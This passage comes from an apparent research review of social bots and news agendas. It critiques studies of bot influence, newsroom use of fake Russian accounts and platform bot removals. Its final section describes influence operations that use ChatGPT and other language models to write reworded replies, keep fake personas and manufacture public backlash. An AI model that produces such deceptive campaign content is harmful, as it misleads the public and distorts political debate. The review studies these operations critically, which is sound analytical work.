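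Studies of two other debates also connect bots with a more negative tone. Miami University (2022) described research on more than 13 million tweets from six dates during Donald Trump's first impeachment. The researchers used machine learning to classify each tweet's author and sentiment, and found that bots contributed significantly to the negative tone and targeted Democrats more than Republicans. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) reports the result in its title from a study of tweets about the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion.

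The Extinction Rebellion researchers also tested whether bots led people or people led bots, in five-minute steps over half an hour. When neither group's activity helped to forecast the other's, they concluded that bots and people were driving the discussion together. They therefore treated a lack of detected influence as evidence that each group influenced the other.

### When the public followed the bots

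In the US–China trade dispute, the order of influence was different. Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Issue Shifting and Attribute Salience*, found that the public followed bots on topics, and both followed media accounts. On the attributes of those topics, bots and the public influenced each other. The media followed bots only in negative tone, which is also where the Ohio bots had most effect. 张 and 王 (2023), in *社交机器人参与社交网络舆论建构的策略分析*, an article on how bots take part in online debate, report that bots were 13 percent of the accounts in the 2019 Twitter discussion of the dispute and posted nearly 20 percent of the content.

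Zhao and Zhang later studied early tweets about the coronavirus hour by hour and again found that the public followed bots. They found no sign that media accounts did (p = 0.25).

The size of the bots' effect in that study depends on the order in which the researchers listed the groups. They used a variance decomposition, which divides the unpredictable part of one group's activity into shares attributed to each group. For the public, the bots' share peaked at 18.5 percent after seven hours and fell to 13 percent after twenty, while the media's rose from zero to 37 percent. But when two groups move within the same hour, the method attributes the shared movement to whichever group is listed first. The first-hour figures, 18 percent for bots and zero for the media, show that bots were listed before the public and the media after it. If the public had been listed first, the bots' share in that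 hour would have been zero.

Zhao and Zhang also suggest that bots slowed the media's influence on the public. That influence peaked after twelve hours in the model that included bots and after two hours in a model without them. But the model with bots used data from the previous eight hours, while the one without them used only the previous two, and this difference alone could have moved the peak.

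Their definition of a bot raises a bigger doubt. They classed the 16.7 percent of accounts that scored above 3 on Botometer's 0-to-5 scale as bots. Zhao and Nisbet (2024), in *Who is Spreading Misinformation?*, a conference draft on the 2020 US election, began with the same cut-off and then checked a sample by hand. About 70 percent of the accounts scoring between 3 and 3.9 looked more like people, so they raised the cut-off to 4. If the same was true of the coronavirus data, many of the "bots" that led the public were people with bot-like habits, such as posting often. The result would then partly mean that heavy Twitter users react to news before everyone else, which is not surprising.

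Another problem is that Zhao and Zhang describe no adjustment for time of day. They measured attention by the number of posts in each hour, which rises when people in English-speaking countries wake up and falls when they go to bed. Bots can post all night, so their daily rhythm may differ from people's, and this difference can make one group seem to lead the other.

The evidence from South Korea is more limited. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theory and practice of agenda setting*, studied tweets about a presidential election there. The media, the bots and the public had related but not identical main topics. The media did not lead either of the other groups. The only consistent order in time was between the bots and the public, and the abstract does not specify which of the two led.

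A second paper, *Who Leads?* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), studied the same question in South Korea's 2022 presidential election, apparently with an overlapping team, but the journal SAGE Open retracted it in August 2025 (*Retraction notice*, 2025). The retraction does not cover the first paper, so one Korean result remains, though a quick search would suggest there are two.

### Brazil and the 2020 US election

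The largest of these studies, *Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025), did not test the direction of influence. Bal and Pacheco used BotometerLite, a simpler version of Botometer, to score more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from August 2018 to June 2022. They concluded that bots repeated a narrow set of messages centered on Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right candidate who won the 2018 presidential election, while people discussed more candidates and issues.

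The comparison of topics covers only October 2018, the month of the election. Bal and Pacheco fitted separate 20-topic models to the bots' tweets and to people's, so the two groups have no shared topics whose shares could be compared. They print five topics for each group, and Bolsonaro's name is among the leading words in two of the five for both. The contrast between bots and people must therefore lie in the other thirty topics, which the paper describes only briefly. Bots may well have covered a narrower range of topics, but the study does not measure how much narrower.

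The evidence is clearer on how the bots tweeted than on what they tweeted about. At the strictest cut-off, 0.9, replies rose from about a quarter of the bots' tweets to nearly 80 percent after the election, while replies stayed between 20 and 40 percent of people's tweets. Original tweets made up only 5 to 10 percent of bot activity at the looser cut-offs. Bots in this period therefore did more than repost, and the bots in the COVID-19 data, which mostly retweeted, may not be typical. But the strictest cut-off leaves the fewest accounts, so a few very active ones could have caused the rise in replies.

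Zhao and Nisbet's draft compares bots, ordinary users, and "elite media", which means news organizations and journalists. They took a random 10 percent of tweets from November 1, 2020 to January 20, 2021 that contained phrases such as "election stolen" or "#stopthesteal". Nearly a quarter of these 1.2 million tweets had become unavailable, which left 926,845. Accounts that Twitter had suspended were therefore missing, and they probably included many bots. Of the accounts that remained, 9.3 percent scored 4 or more.

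All three groups discussed the election race, the courts, the attack on the US Capitol and the media. In their draft, Zhao and Nisbet infer from this overlap that the groups might have influenced each other. But any three groups that tweeted about the 2020 election would have shared those subjects. The elite media group also had just 29 accounts, and the researchers divided its 78 tweets into 18 topics, or about four tweets per topic. Zhao and Nisbet acknowledge that comparing topics in this way "is not solid enough" and recommend tracking them over time.

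### Bots and false news

Most research on bots and misinformation dates from when bots were scripted, and three studies shaped the debate. *The Spread of Low-Credibility Content by Social Bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) traced about 400,000 articles from unreliable websites through 14 million tweets in 2016 and 2017. Bots were about 6 percent of the accounts and posted about 31 percent of the tweets that linked to these articles. They were most active in the first seconds after an article appeared, and they often mentioned accounts with many followers to try to get them to share the link. People retweeted bots' posts about as readily as posts by other people.

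Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, seemed to find the opposite. They followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. False stories spread faster and reached more people than true ones. Bots sped up both equally, so the researchers concluded that people caused the difference.

The two results are compatible. Bots could post links to unreliable sites at five times the rate expected from their numbers, and people could still be the reason that false stories spread faster than true ones. Shao and colleagues also rated whole websites, so an accurate article on an unreliable site counted as low-credibility content, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues rated individual stories, but only those that fact-checkers had examined.

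Both studies depended on software to identify the bots. Science Media Center Germany's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation* collects expert reactions to Shao and colleagues. One is from a researcher whose group had criticized their detection methods several times and who was skeptical of fighting disinformation mainly by looking for bots. The researcher also thought that Twitter might have reduced the visibility of some tweets after bots amplified them. If so, a count of the bots' posts would overstate how many people they reached.

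González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) measured visibility more directly in *Bots Are Less Central than Verified Accounts during Contentious Political Events*, which covers the Catalan independence referendum of 2017 and the French "yellow vest" protests of 2018. Verified accounts were far more visible than bots, although bots attracted more attention than ordinary unverified users. At the time, Twitter gave its verification badge mainly to public figures and organizations whose identity it had confirmed. X now sells the badge, so the same study today would compare bots with a different group of verified accounts.

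Research on the 2020 US election shows that bots were among the most active accounts spreading false claims. In Zhao and Nisbet's data, bots were only 9.3 percent of all accounts but 380 of the 1,144 accounts (33 percent) that posted at least 30 times. The search terms also caught tweets that corrected the claims, so not all of the tweets were misinformation. USC (2020) reported on a study of more than 240 million election tweets, in which right-leaning bots outnumbered left-leaning ones four to one. Most of the bots promoted right-leaning conspiracy theories.

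The newest work suggests that an organized campaign can push a false story into public conversation without relying on bots. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invented stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In one false story, his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry. The operation mostly used influencers to spread the stories, much as marketing companies do, until people who believed them began to repeat them.

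Warren and Linvill's team tracked eleven such stories on X over a year and a half. For each one, they measured the share of posts about Zelenskyy that contained a word identifying the story, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". That share was close to zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8 percent in the week after.

This is stronger evidence of influence than any Granger test in this field, because it is hard to think of a real event that would have made people suddenly connect Zelenskyy with Cartier. The average may overstate the effect of a typical story, since the team chose well-documented stories and others may have disappeared unnoticed. The 8 percent presumably includes people who mentioned a story to debunk it, but they still helped make it a topic, and Linvill argues that the aim was to change what people talk about.

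### Why the results on the press differ

The studies conflict less over the press than they seem to. The newspapers in the Ohio sample did not follow bots, and neither did the two centrist newspapers in the COVID-19 study. In that study, only the two liberal outlets seemed to follow bots, and none of the other studies tested partisan national outlets separately.

The studies also measure the press differently. Duan and colleagues used stories on news websites, while the others that tested the direction of influence used the outlets' posts on Twitter. These media accounts followed bots only in the negative tone of the trade dispute and on a single issue in Ohio, although posts might be expected to respond more readily than website stories to activity on Twitter, since whoever runs the account is looking at it.

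Timing could explain part of the difference. Zhao and Zhang's coronavirus model covered only the previous eight hours. If a reporter noticed a topic on Monday afternoon and published a story on Tuesday evening, that model would miss the link. A daily model could detect it, but would miss responses within the same day. Nobody has yet run both kinds of model on the same tweets and stories.

The Ohio and COVID-19 studies both found that bots follow people. 卢 and 王's study of heated public events on the Chinese network Weibo offers some support, concluding that bots did more to amplify opinion than to lead it. Zhao and Zhang's two studies are the exceptions, but their loose cut-off for bots and their use of hourly post counts could both have made the bots in the coronavirus data appear to lead.

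| Study | Did bots follow people? | Did people follow bots? | Did the press follow bots? | Design choices that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, COVID-19, March–May 2020 | Yes, on 10 of 33 topics | No (3 topics, all negative) | Liberal outlets on 6 topics, conservative on 2, centrist on none | News websites; daily data; Botometer cut-off of 0.7 |
| Arceneaux and colleagues, Ohio, May–November 2022 | Yes, on 8 of 17 issues | On 1 issue | On 1 issue | Newspapers' tweets; issues fixed in advance; Tweetbotornot cut-off of 0.5 |
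| Zhao and Zhang, coronavirus, one week in early 2020 | No | Yes, for about nine hours | No | Media accounts; hourly post counts; Botometer cut-off of 3 out of 5 |
| Zhao and Zhang, US–China trade dispute | On some attributes | On topics and some attributes | Only in negative tone | Media accounts; separate tests for topics, attributes and tone |
| Zhang and colleagues, South Korean presidential election | Linked in time, leader unclear | Linked in time, leader unclear | No consistent order | Tweets about a single election |

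## Do newsrooms take cues from bots?

The studies described so far compare what bots posted with what outlets published, and none recorded what a journalist saw or why a story ran. Research on newsrooms fills part of that gap. Journalists look to social media for story ideas and signs of public opinion, and many outlets have quoted fake accounts as if they belonged to ordinary citizens. There is much less evidence that automated accounts changed what the news covered, and it comes mainly from one unpublished draft with a serious timing problem.

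### From a boosted post to a news story

In the bus-fares example, bots pushed a topic onto a trending list, a reporter wrote a story about it, and the story set off more posts. Bots can have the same effect by inflating counts of likes and reposts. If they do this for a little-known politician, a reporter may decide that the public is interested and write a story, perhaps quoting a few of the posts.

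In *Social media bots influence political news coverage*, Singh (2024) describes most of this route and notes that its first step is very hard to check. A reader who sees 5,000 likes cannot tell how many came from people, whereas a false statement can be compared with the facts.

Many journalists look for stories on social media. Singh cites a survey, published in 2019, in which about 60 percent of American journalists used it to find story ideas. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, about three-quarters of the journalists who used social media for work found it helpful for identifying stories to cover. Most of the journalists in the Pew survey also thought that social media was bad for journalism in general. Neither survey shows how much a high count of likes influences reporters, and both predate most of the changes that Elon Musk made at Twitter after buying it in October 2022.

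Experiments come closer to showing influence. Journalism researchers Logan Molyneux and Shannon McGregor asked working US journalists to judge how newsworthy headlines were, with some made to look like tweets and others like Associated Press stories. Journalists who relied on Twitter in their work rated the tweets as highly as the AP stories, while those who used it less rated the tweets lower. In later work, Molyneux and McGregor argue that journalists have given Twitter some of their own authority because they tend to paste in tweets as ready-made content instead of questioning them as they normally would a source.

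An experiment with 143 Flemish political journalists tested how reporters judge public opinion. The journalists said polls were more representative than Twitter, but a selection of citizens' tweets influenced their estimates of public opinion more than anything else they were shown, especially on lighter subjects. Bots could exploit this influence by pushing a few posts into a reporter's view.

Tweets quoted in news stories also affect readers. In the *'Vox Twitterati'* experiment, readers saw stories about a new highway, or about merging health and social care in Britain, with embedded tweets presented as the views of ordinary people. The paper's title describes the effects as "powerful".

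The best evidence that posts can directly change news coverage concerns a very prominent human, Donald Trump. In *Trumping the News*, Marques Pereira used data from 2015 to 2020, in 15-minute intervals, to compare the subjects covered on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC just before and after Trump tweeted. After a tweet about an issue, the channels spent an average of 1 minute 28 seconds more on it, about four times as much as before. Their coverage of the issue had not been rising in the minutes before the tweet, so Trump was probably not just reacting to television. This is much more convincing than a test on daily data, because few outside events would repeatedly lead Trump and three channels to the same subject within the same few minutes.

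The paper also supports the last step of the route, in which coverage influences the public. After CNN showed one of Trump's tweets, its viewers' approval of him fell by 6 percent relative to similar people who did not watch cable news. These findings don't show that bots have the same power. A president's tweet is news because of who wrote it, but a bot has to make an unknown person's post look popular enough to be news.

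### Russian accounts quoted as ordinary Americans

The clearest documented failure by newsrooms involves the Internet Research Agency, the Russian operation that posted under invented American identities. In 2017 Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 accounts that it linked to the agency. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), a report by Josephine Lukito, Chris Wells and others at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, searched for the 100 most-retweeted of these accounts in 33 major US outlets from the start of 2015 to September 2017. It found their tweets in 116 articles, with at least one in every outlet except Vice.

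In 64 percent of the articles, the Russian account's tweet was used as opinion, typically as one of several tweets meant to show what "Twitter" thought. CJR's *Most major outlets have used Russian tweets as sources for partisan opinion*, a summary of the research by Lukito and Wells, gives an example from June 2017. HuffPost built a story about the reaction to a CNN host's remark about an Indian-American spelling champion around six tweets. One was from @Crystal1Johnson, an account that the agency ran.

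More than a third of the 116 articles used Twitter as their only source, and in 12 percent, or about 14 articles, the only source was the Russian account. A fact-checker would have passed nearly all of the tweets, because only about 5 percent contained false claims and the deception was in the speaker's identity. *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, a later journal article on this research by Lukito, Suk and colleagues, again concludes that most of the embedded tweets served as the voice of the public.

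Partisan outlets quoted the accounts most often, and outlets on both sides mostly chose accounts that posed as conservatives. Conservative outlets quoted them with approval, and liberal outlets quoted them to show how extreme conservatives were. *HuffPost* used @TEN_GOP, which posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans, to illustrate conservative anger over an Oscar for an Iranian film director. Editors who want a provocative quotation from the other side have little reason to check whether its author is real.

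The 116 articles are a small number for 33 outlets over 33 months, as some of these outlets published thousands of articles in that time. Only 5 percent of the articles were about the 2016 election, and the accounts appeared most often in early 2017, after Trump had won. Five accounts supplied 78 percent of the references. The search covered only the 100 most popular known accounts, so the true number of fake citizens in the news must be higher.

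It is also unclear how much this evidence applies to bots. The report does not establish how automated the accounts were, and Twitter seems to have considered them mostly human-run, because it listed 50,258 automated Russian-linked accounts separately. The research does show a weakness in how reporters check whom they are quoting, which a bot posing as an ordinary citizen could exploit as easily as a person paid to do so.

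One correction suggests that the identity of a quoted account mattered little to some stories. In March 2017 *The Washington Post* embedded a tweet from a Russian account about a photograph of a Muslim woman walking past a victim of a terrorist attack. After Twitter suspended the account, the paper replaced the tweet with one from the white nationalist Richard Spencer showing the same photograph, and left the rest of the story unchanged.

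### When Twitter removed or disabled the bots

A more direct way to measure the bots' influence is to see what happens when they suddenly disappear. Twitter came close to this twice, when it deleted suspected bots in 2018 and when it disrupted the tools they ran on in late 2022. Researchers call such events natural experiments, because an outside decision changes conditions for some people and not for others. They can reveal the bots' influence only if nothing else relevant changed for the same people at the same time.

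In July 2018 Twitter removed millions of accounts, and users had no say in how or when. *Fake It 'Til You Make It* (2020), by Bruno Castanho Silva and Sven-Oliver Proksch, studied how the deletions affected the follower counts of members of every national parliament in the European Union. The losses were concentrated among radical-right politicians, particularly those strongly opposed to the EU.

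The design gives good evidence about whose follower counts included suspicious accounts, because politicians could not have prepared for the deletions. It does not show who created or paid for those accounts, since anybody can make bots follow a politician, including an opponent who wants to embarrass them. It also includes no data on news coverage, so it shows that some politicians looked more popular than they were, but not that any reporter was misled.

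Castanho Silva and Proksch (2022) also corrected the published article's description of their models, which used random effects for party and country, not fixed effects. Fixed effects would have compared only politicians within the same party, so the models could not have measured a difference between radical-right parties and others. Random effects allow that comparison, but they require the assumption that whatever else distinguishes the parties is unrelated to the factors being studied.

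Singh's paper covers the news media, but it is a preliminary draft from November 2024, so its results are provisional. Singh measured how many bots engaged with members of the US Congress by collecting the accounts that liked or retweeted their tweets in the two weeks before and after the midterm elections of November 8, 2022. Singh ran a random sample of those accounts through Botometer and counted an account as a bot if it scored 4 or more out of 5. This gave usable estimates for 382 members. On average, 11 percent of the accounts that engaged with a member counted as bots.

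Many bots worked through Twitter's API, which lets outside programs read and post tweets. The API began to fail after Musk bought the company, and in February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access. Singh treats November 30, 2022 as the dividing line. If bots had been inflating some members' popularity, those members should have lost followers after that date. If reporters had been responding to the inflated popularity, those members should also have lost coverage.

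Both things happened. Until November, members with many bots and members with few had gained followers in parallel, and afterward the first group fell behind. Facebook likes and Instagram followers showed no such change. Singh then counted how often each member's name appeared in online news articles and on national television channels up to February 2024. The model for online articles allows each member a constant level of coverage and each month a common rise or fall. It estimates the change in a member's daily articles after November as

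$$\Delta = 0.196 - 8.733 \times b$$

where $b$ is the share of bots among the accounts that engaged with the member. At a share of 20 percent, this is 0.196 − 1.747, or about 1.55 fewer articles a day. Singh gives these changes for two typical cases:

| Daily mentions after November 2022 | Member with 6% bots | Member with 20% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Online news articles | −0.32 | −1.55 |
| Fox News | +0.02 | −0.07 |
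| CNN | +0.04 | −0.03 |

The average member appeared in about five articles a day, so a loss of 1.55 is nearly a third. The television figures amount to about two mentions a month on Fox News and fewer than one on CNN. Online coverage also fell about three times as much on news sites that experts rate as less reliable. Singh thinks these sites give more weight to popularity on social media. But ratings were available for only 31 percent of the articles, and the largest source in the less reliable group was Yahoo, which republishes a lot of other outlets' work.

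Singh's dividing line is a problem because the midterms took place three weeks earlier. Singh's data show that members in close races had more bots than others, by about 4.5 percentage points. A senator fighting for a seat in Nevada gets national attention in October and much less in January, with or without bots. Allowing each member a constant level of coverage doesn't remove this change, and the monthly adjustment removes only changes that all members share.

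Democrats lost control of the House of Representatives in January 2023, which makes the problem worse because Singh found more bots around Democrats than around Republicans. Zoe Lofgren and Adam Smith, two Democrats in the data, lost their committee chairs that month, and Carolyn Bourdeaux, another, left Congress. Reporters had good reasons unrelated to bots to write less about all three.

The check against Facebook and Instagram does not remove this kind of doubt either. Some people left Twitter because they disliked Musk, and if they were disproportionately Democrats, Democratic members would have lost real followers on Twitter but kept them on Instagram. The effect is also surprisingly large. When bots made up 20 percent of the accounts engaging with a member, the estimated loss was almost a third of that member's coverage, so newsrooms would have had to react more than proportionally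 to the missing bots.

Senators who were not running in 2022 could provide a simple test of Singh's explanation. They made up about two-thirds of the Senate, and control of the chamber did not change that winter. If those with many bots also lost coverage, the explanation would become much more likely. Running the same comparison after an earlier midterm, when the API did not change, would also help show how much coverage of members in close races normally drops.

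The two natural experiments differ on which politicians have bots. The European losses were on the radical right, but in the American data moderate Democrats had the most bots, and Republicans with extreme views had no more than other Republicans. One study counted followers and the other counted accounts that like or retweet, and the studies were four years apart. Neither pattern is enough to establish a general rule about which politicians benefit.

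### Brands, bots and the firms that count them

Public arguments about bots and the news usually concern a specific controversy, and the numbers often come from a company with something to sell. In 2024 the activist Robby Starbuck campaigned on social media against the diversity policies of American companies, and Tractor Supply, John Deere and Harley-Davidson changed theirs. Axios' *Bots fuel "viral" posts on social media, distorting public sentiment* reported that Jackson Spalding, a public relations firm, believed bots had produced much of the social media activity.

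The firm's evidence was that the companies' reversals drew 77 percent more media mentions than the original campaigns. It argued that the reversals should have calmed things down if tens of thousands of people had really been following the campaigns, but that national coverage brought in new people instead. However, a large company giving in to an activist is a bigger story than the activist's complaint, so the reversals would probably have drawn more coverage even if every earlier post had been genuine. Axios also quoted the head of CHEQ, a cybersecurity company, on the threat that bots pose to democracy. Cybersecurity companies profit from concern about bots, and Jackson Spalding advises clients on how to respond to such campaigns.

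A similar dispute followed in August 2025, when the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel replaced its logo, a man leaning on a barrel, with plain lettering. Conservatives accused the company of abandoning its traditions, and the share price fell. Within about a week, Trump had called for the old logo and the company had restored it. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported figures from PeakMetrics, a firm whose software tracks online narratives and flags likely bots. During 24 hours early in the backlash, about 44 percent of the posts on X that mentioned Cracker Barrel came from likely bots, as did 49 percent of those calling for a boycott.

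These figures do not show that the backlash was fake, although many people took them that way. The 44 percent is bots' share of posts, which is normally higher than their share of accounts. Ng and Carley found that bots made up a similar share of accounts in the US election debate, so 44 percent looks fairly ordinary for a political argument on X. Outsiders also cannot check how PeakMetrics, which sells bot detection, identifies bots.

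The order of events is evidence against bots having created the story. The company announced the logo itself, giving business reporters something to cover, and critics with large followings, including Donald Trump Jr., attacked it early on. The fall in the share price was also news in its own right. Bots may well have made the anger look more widespread, and perhaps made the company more nervous. But a total for a whole day cannot show whether they became active before or after the first critical stories.

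In December 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, reported that coordinated accounts had inflated the reach on X of Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist livestreamer. It examined who reposted 20 of his recent posts within 30 minutes of each one appearing. Of those early reposts, 61 percent came from accounts that had done the same for more than one of the posts, and 92 percent of these repeat accounts were anonymous. The institute argued that the press had mistaken this activity for real influence.

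The method measures coordination more than automation. Fuentes urges his audience to repost him, and devoted fans with notifications on would produce the same pattern, in which the same accounts repost him early each time. Anonymity is also weak evidence of bots, since people who admire a white nationalist have obvious reasons to hide their names. It would be useful to compare Fuentes with commentators who have equally devoted audiences but aren't suspected of benefiting from bots.

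Here too, news organizations had other reasons to cover Fuentes. They had done so for years, notably after he dined with Trump in November 2022. Interest grew in the fall of 2025, when conservatives argued over the direction of their movement after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and again when Tucker Carlson interviewed Fuentes in late October. Editors would probably have assigned the story without seeing any repost counts. Inflated counts could still have affected how important the coverage made him seem, but that is harder to test than whether they affected the decision to run it.

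## What changes when language models write the posts and replies?

A language-model bot can join almost any conversation, whereas the bots in the earlier studies mostly repeated other people's words. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have exposed many networks of these bots, some with thousands of accounts, but most of the accounts got very little attention. The best evidence that AI changes which topics a propagandist covers comes from a fake news site, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended the change.

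### What a language model adds

In the bus-fares example, a scripted bot can act only after somebody mentions fares. A language-model bot can also reply to a post about something else, such as a burst water main, and say that the council would have money for pipes if it ran the buses properly.

A language-model bot can also keep up a persona, such as a retired nurse who distrusts the mayor and answers gardening questions in the same voice. *Only Skin Deep AI Lifestyle Accounts Influencing Political Discourse* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network of this kind from before the 2024 US election. Its accounts posed as models, jewelry sellers and artists while promoting partisan views.

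The third difference is that language models can vary the wording of a message. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes older campaigns in which many accounts pasted the same message to make a topic look prominent. Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a claim, an effect that psychologists call illusory truth. With a language model, three hundred accounts can each word the same complaint differently, so readers have less reason to suspect that the complaints have one source.

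Rewording would also change what researchers count. In the COVID-19 study, three-quarters of the bots' posts were plain retweets, which anyone can trace to their authors. If the bots had reworded those tweets, the same activity would have appeared in the data as original posts by accounts expressing their own views.

### Networks exposed since 2023

In 2023, Yang and Menczer described one of the first large cases, a network often called fox8. According to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a summary by their research center, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to write posts. The accounts also posted stolen pictures, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news websites. Their coordination exposed them as bots, but software that analyzed only the text could not distinguish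 them from people.

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 accounts on X that posted about the 2024 US elections. By September of that year, the accounts had posted more than 130,000 times, always in reply to real users. They posed as American conservatives, supported Trump, attacked Democratic candidates in four Senate races and took sides in two Republican primaries. Some posts revealed that a language model had written them. One reply to Senator Sherrod Brown identified its author as an AI model trained by OpenAI, and after the operators switched to a less restricted model in June, that model frequently signed its posts.

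The operators chose which candidates to promote, but the topics came mostly from the posts the bots replied to, so the network covered a very wide range of issues. It campaigned on only two issues of its own, a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and a voter identification law in North Carolina. A Granger test would probably show these bots following people, because they posted about most topics only after somebody else had. The test would not detect what Linvill and Warren think was the purpose, to make candidates and positions look more popular than they were.

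The bots also made little use of their ability to converse. If someone answered them, they did not respond.

Other networks reworded what people had already written. CyberCX (2024), an Australian security company, reported that a Chinese-language model controlled at least 5,000 accounts on X, and named the network Green Cicada. UTS (2024), a university in Sydney, reported that the accounts turned real people's posts into new posts and replies, which boosted divisive subjects such as Australia's debate about nuclear power. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) reported in *A New Brood* that the network had returned. Its accounts now posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and commented on each country's politics and culture. The researchers thought it very likely that the network came from China and used a language model, based on its coordinated messages and the structure of its text.

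AI companies can see what the people running these operations ask a model to write. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a campaign that OpenAI called "Sneer Review". Chinese operators had ChatGPT write hostile comments about a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then had it write a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash, so they supplied both the public reaction and the news story about it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write and translate material for the Russian propaganda network Rybar, and apparently also to supply material to a wider set of accounts on X and Telegram.

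The best-documented recent case is a Chinese campaign against American data centers, because an AI company, a platform and an independent researcher all examined it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for English comments and cartoons claiming that AI was raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Fake accounts posted the results on X with links to real news stories about power prices.

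After X announced in August 2026 that it had found 200 Chinese accounts posting about AI and energy, Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag that appears in both X's screenshots and OpenAI's report. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, probably because X had suspended them so quickly. X's announcement had 3.2 million views, so it spread the story far more than the bots had.

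Both companies had a stake in the subject, because OpenAI needs data centers, X belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, and talk of foreign bots can make local opposition to data centers look less genuine. But OpenAI called the debate legitimate and wrote that it had found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. The underlying complaint about electricity prices was also real. Moon cited a Goldman Sachs figure that prices were 6.9 percent higher in February 2026 than a year earlier.

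### How much attention the accounts won

Most of the known accounts got little engagement. The Clemson network's 130,000 replies earned 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 replies. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's analysis of Russian and Chinese influence accounts from 2024 to 2026, reports a similar rate for a typical fake account, one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. But about fifteen accounts got 17 to 22 engagements per post.

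An American network reported by The Insider, an investigative news site, seems to be an exception. Nearly half of its posts received likes or comments, and the network drew 4.7 million views in total. The 123,000 replies that The Insider said the network had received make more sense as replies that the bots wrote. Each would then have an average of 38 views, close to the "several dozen" that Linvill and Warren found for a typical reply in the network they studied.

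| Accounts | Activity | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Clemson network, 2024 | Over 130,000 replies by 686 accounts | 5,584 likes and reposts; several dozen views for a typical reply |
| American network, accounts mostly created in fall 2024 (The Insider) | Probably 123,000 replies | 4.7 million views; nearly half of the posts received likes or comments |
| Russian and Chinese accounts, 2024–2026 (Two Six Technologies) | – | One engagement per 3–50 posts for a typical account; 17–22 per post for about 15 accounts |
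| Data-center campaign, January 2026 (Stan) | 90 posts found | No engagement for at least 59 accounts |

Likes and reposts are an incomplete measure of how many people a replying bot reaches, because someone who reads a senator's post may see the reply below it and scroll on without reacting. At 40 views each, the Clemson network's replies would have had about five million views in total, though some people may have been counted more than once and some viewers may have been bots. The network's preferred candidate lost in both Republican primaries, so there is no sign that those views changed a result.

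The known networks may also be unrepresentative. Several were discovered because public posts revealed that a model had written them or because the accounts repeated one another too closely, and more careful operators would avoid both mistakes. Two Six Technologies thinks Russia and China are already moving from large numbers of low-effort posts to accounts that behave more like people.

However, the most successful operation OpenAI has reported did not depend on mass posting. OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays among a few accounts on one platform, to 6. In its June 2026 report, it gave a 1 to a second Chinese campaign, which criticized American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Chinese commenting operation that scored 2 and often got replies only from its own accounts.

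The first operation to reach 5 was Russian, and OpenAI disclosed it on October 8, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a false think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators claimed in those reports that news outlets had picked up their false stories, though they had reason to exaggerate to their superiors. Like Storm-1516, which relied on influencers, the operation reached an audience by getting other people to speak for it.

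OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers an Iranian operation that both posted comments in bulk and placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the same operators with and without a language model, which none of these cases does, though it studies a website and not a network of bots. The website, DC Weekly, looked like a Washington news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including the one about Zelenskyy's yachts, and surrounded them with thousands of ordinary articles to look like a real newspaper.

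Until September 20, 2023, DC Weekly copied those ordinary articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date it used a language model to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the change by the disappearance of copied sentences and by an article published that day with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had written it. They analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

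After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers compared the AI period with the site's busier months because it had published much less than usual in the two months just before the switch, and using those months would have made the increase look larger. They could not rule out that something else in the operation, such as its budget, changed at the same time.

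To measure the range of topics, they fitted a topic model with 28 topics to each period. They then calculated the entropy of each article, a measure of how evenly it is spread over the topics:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

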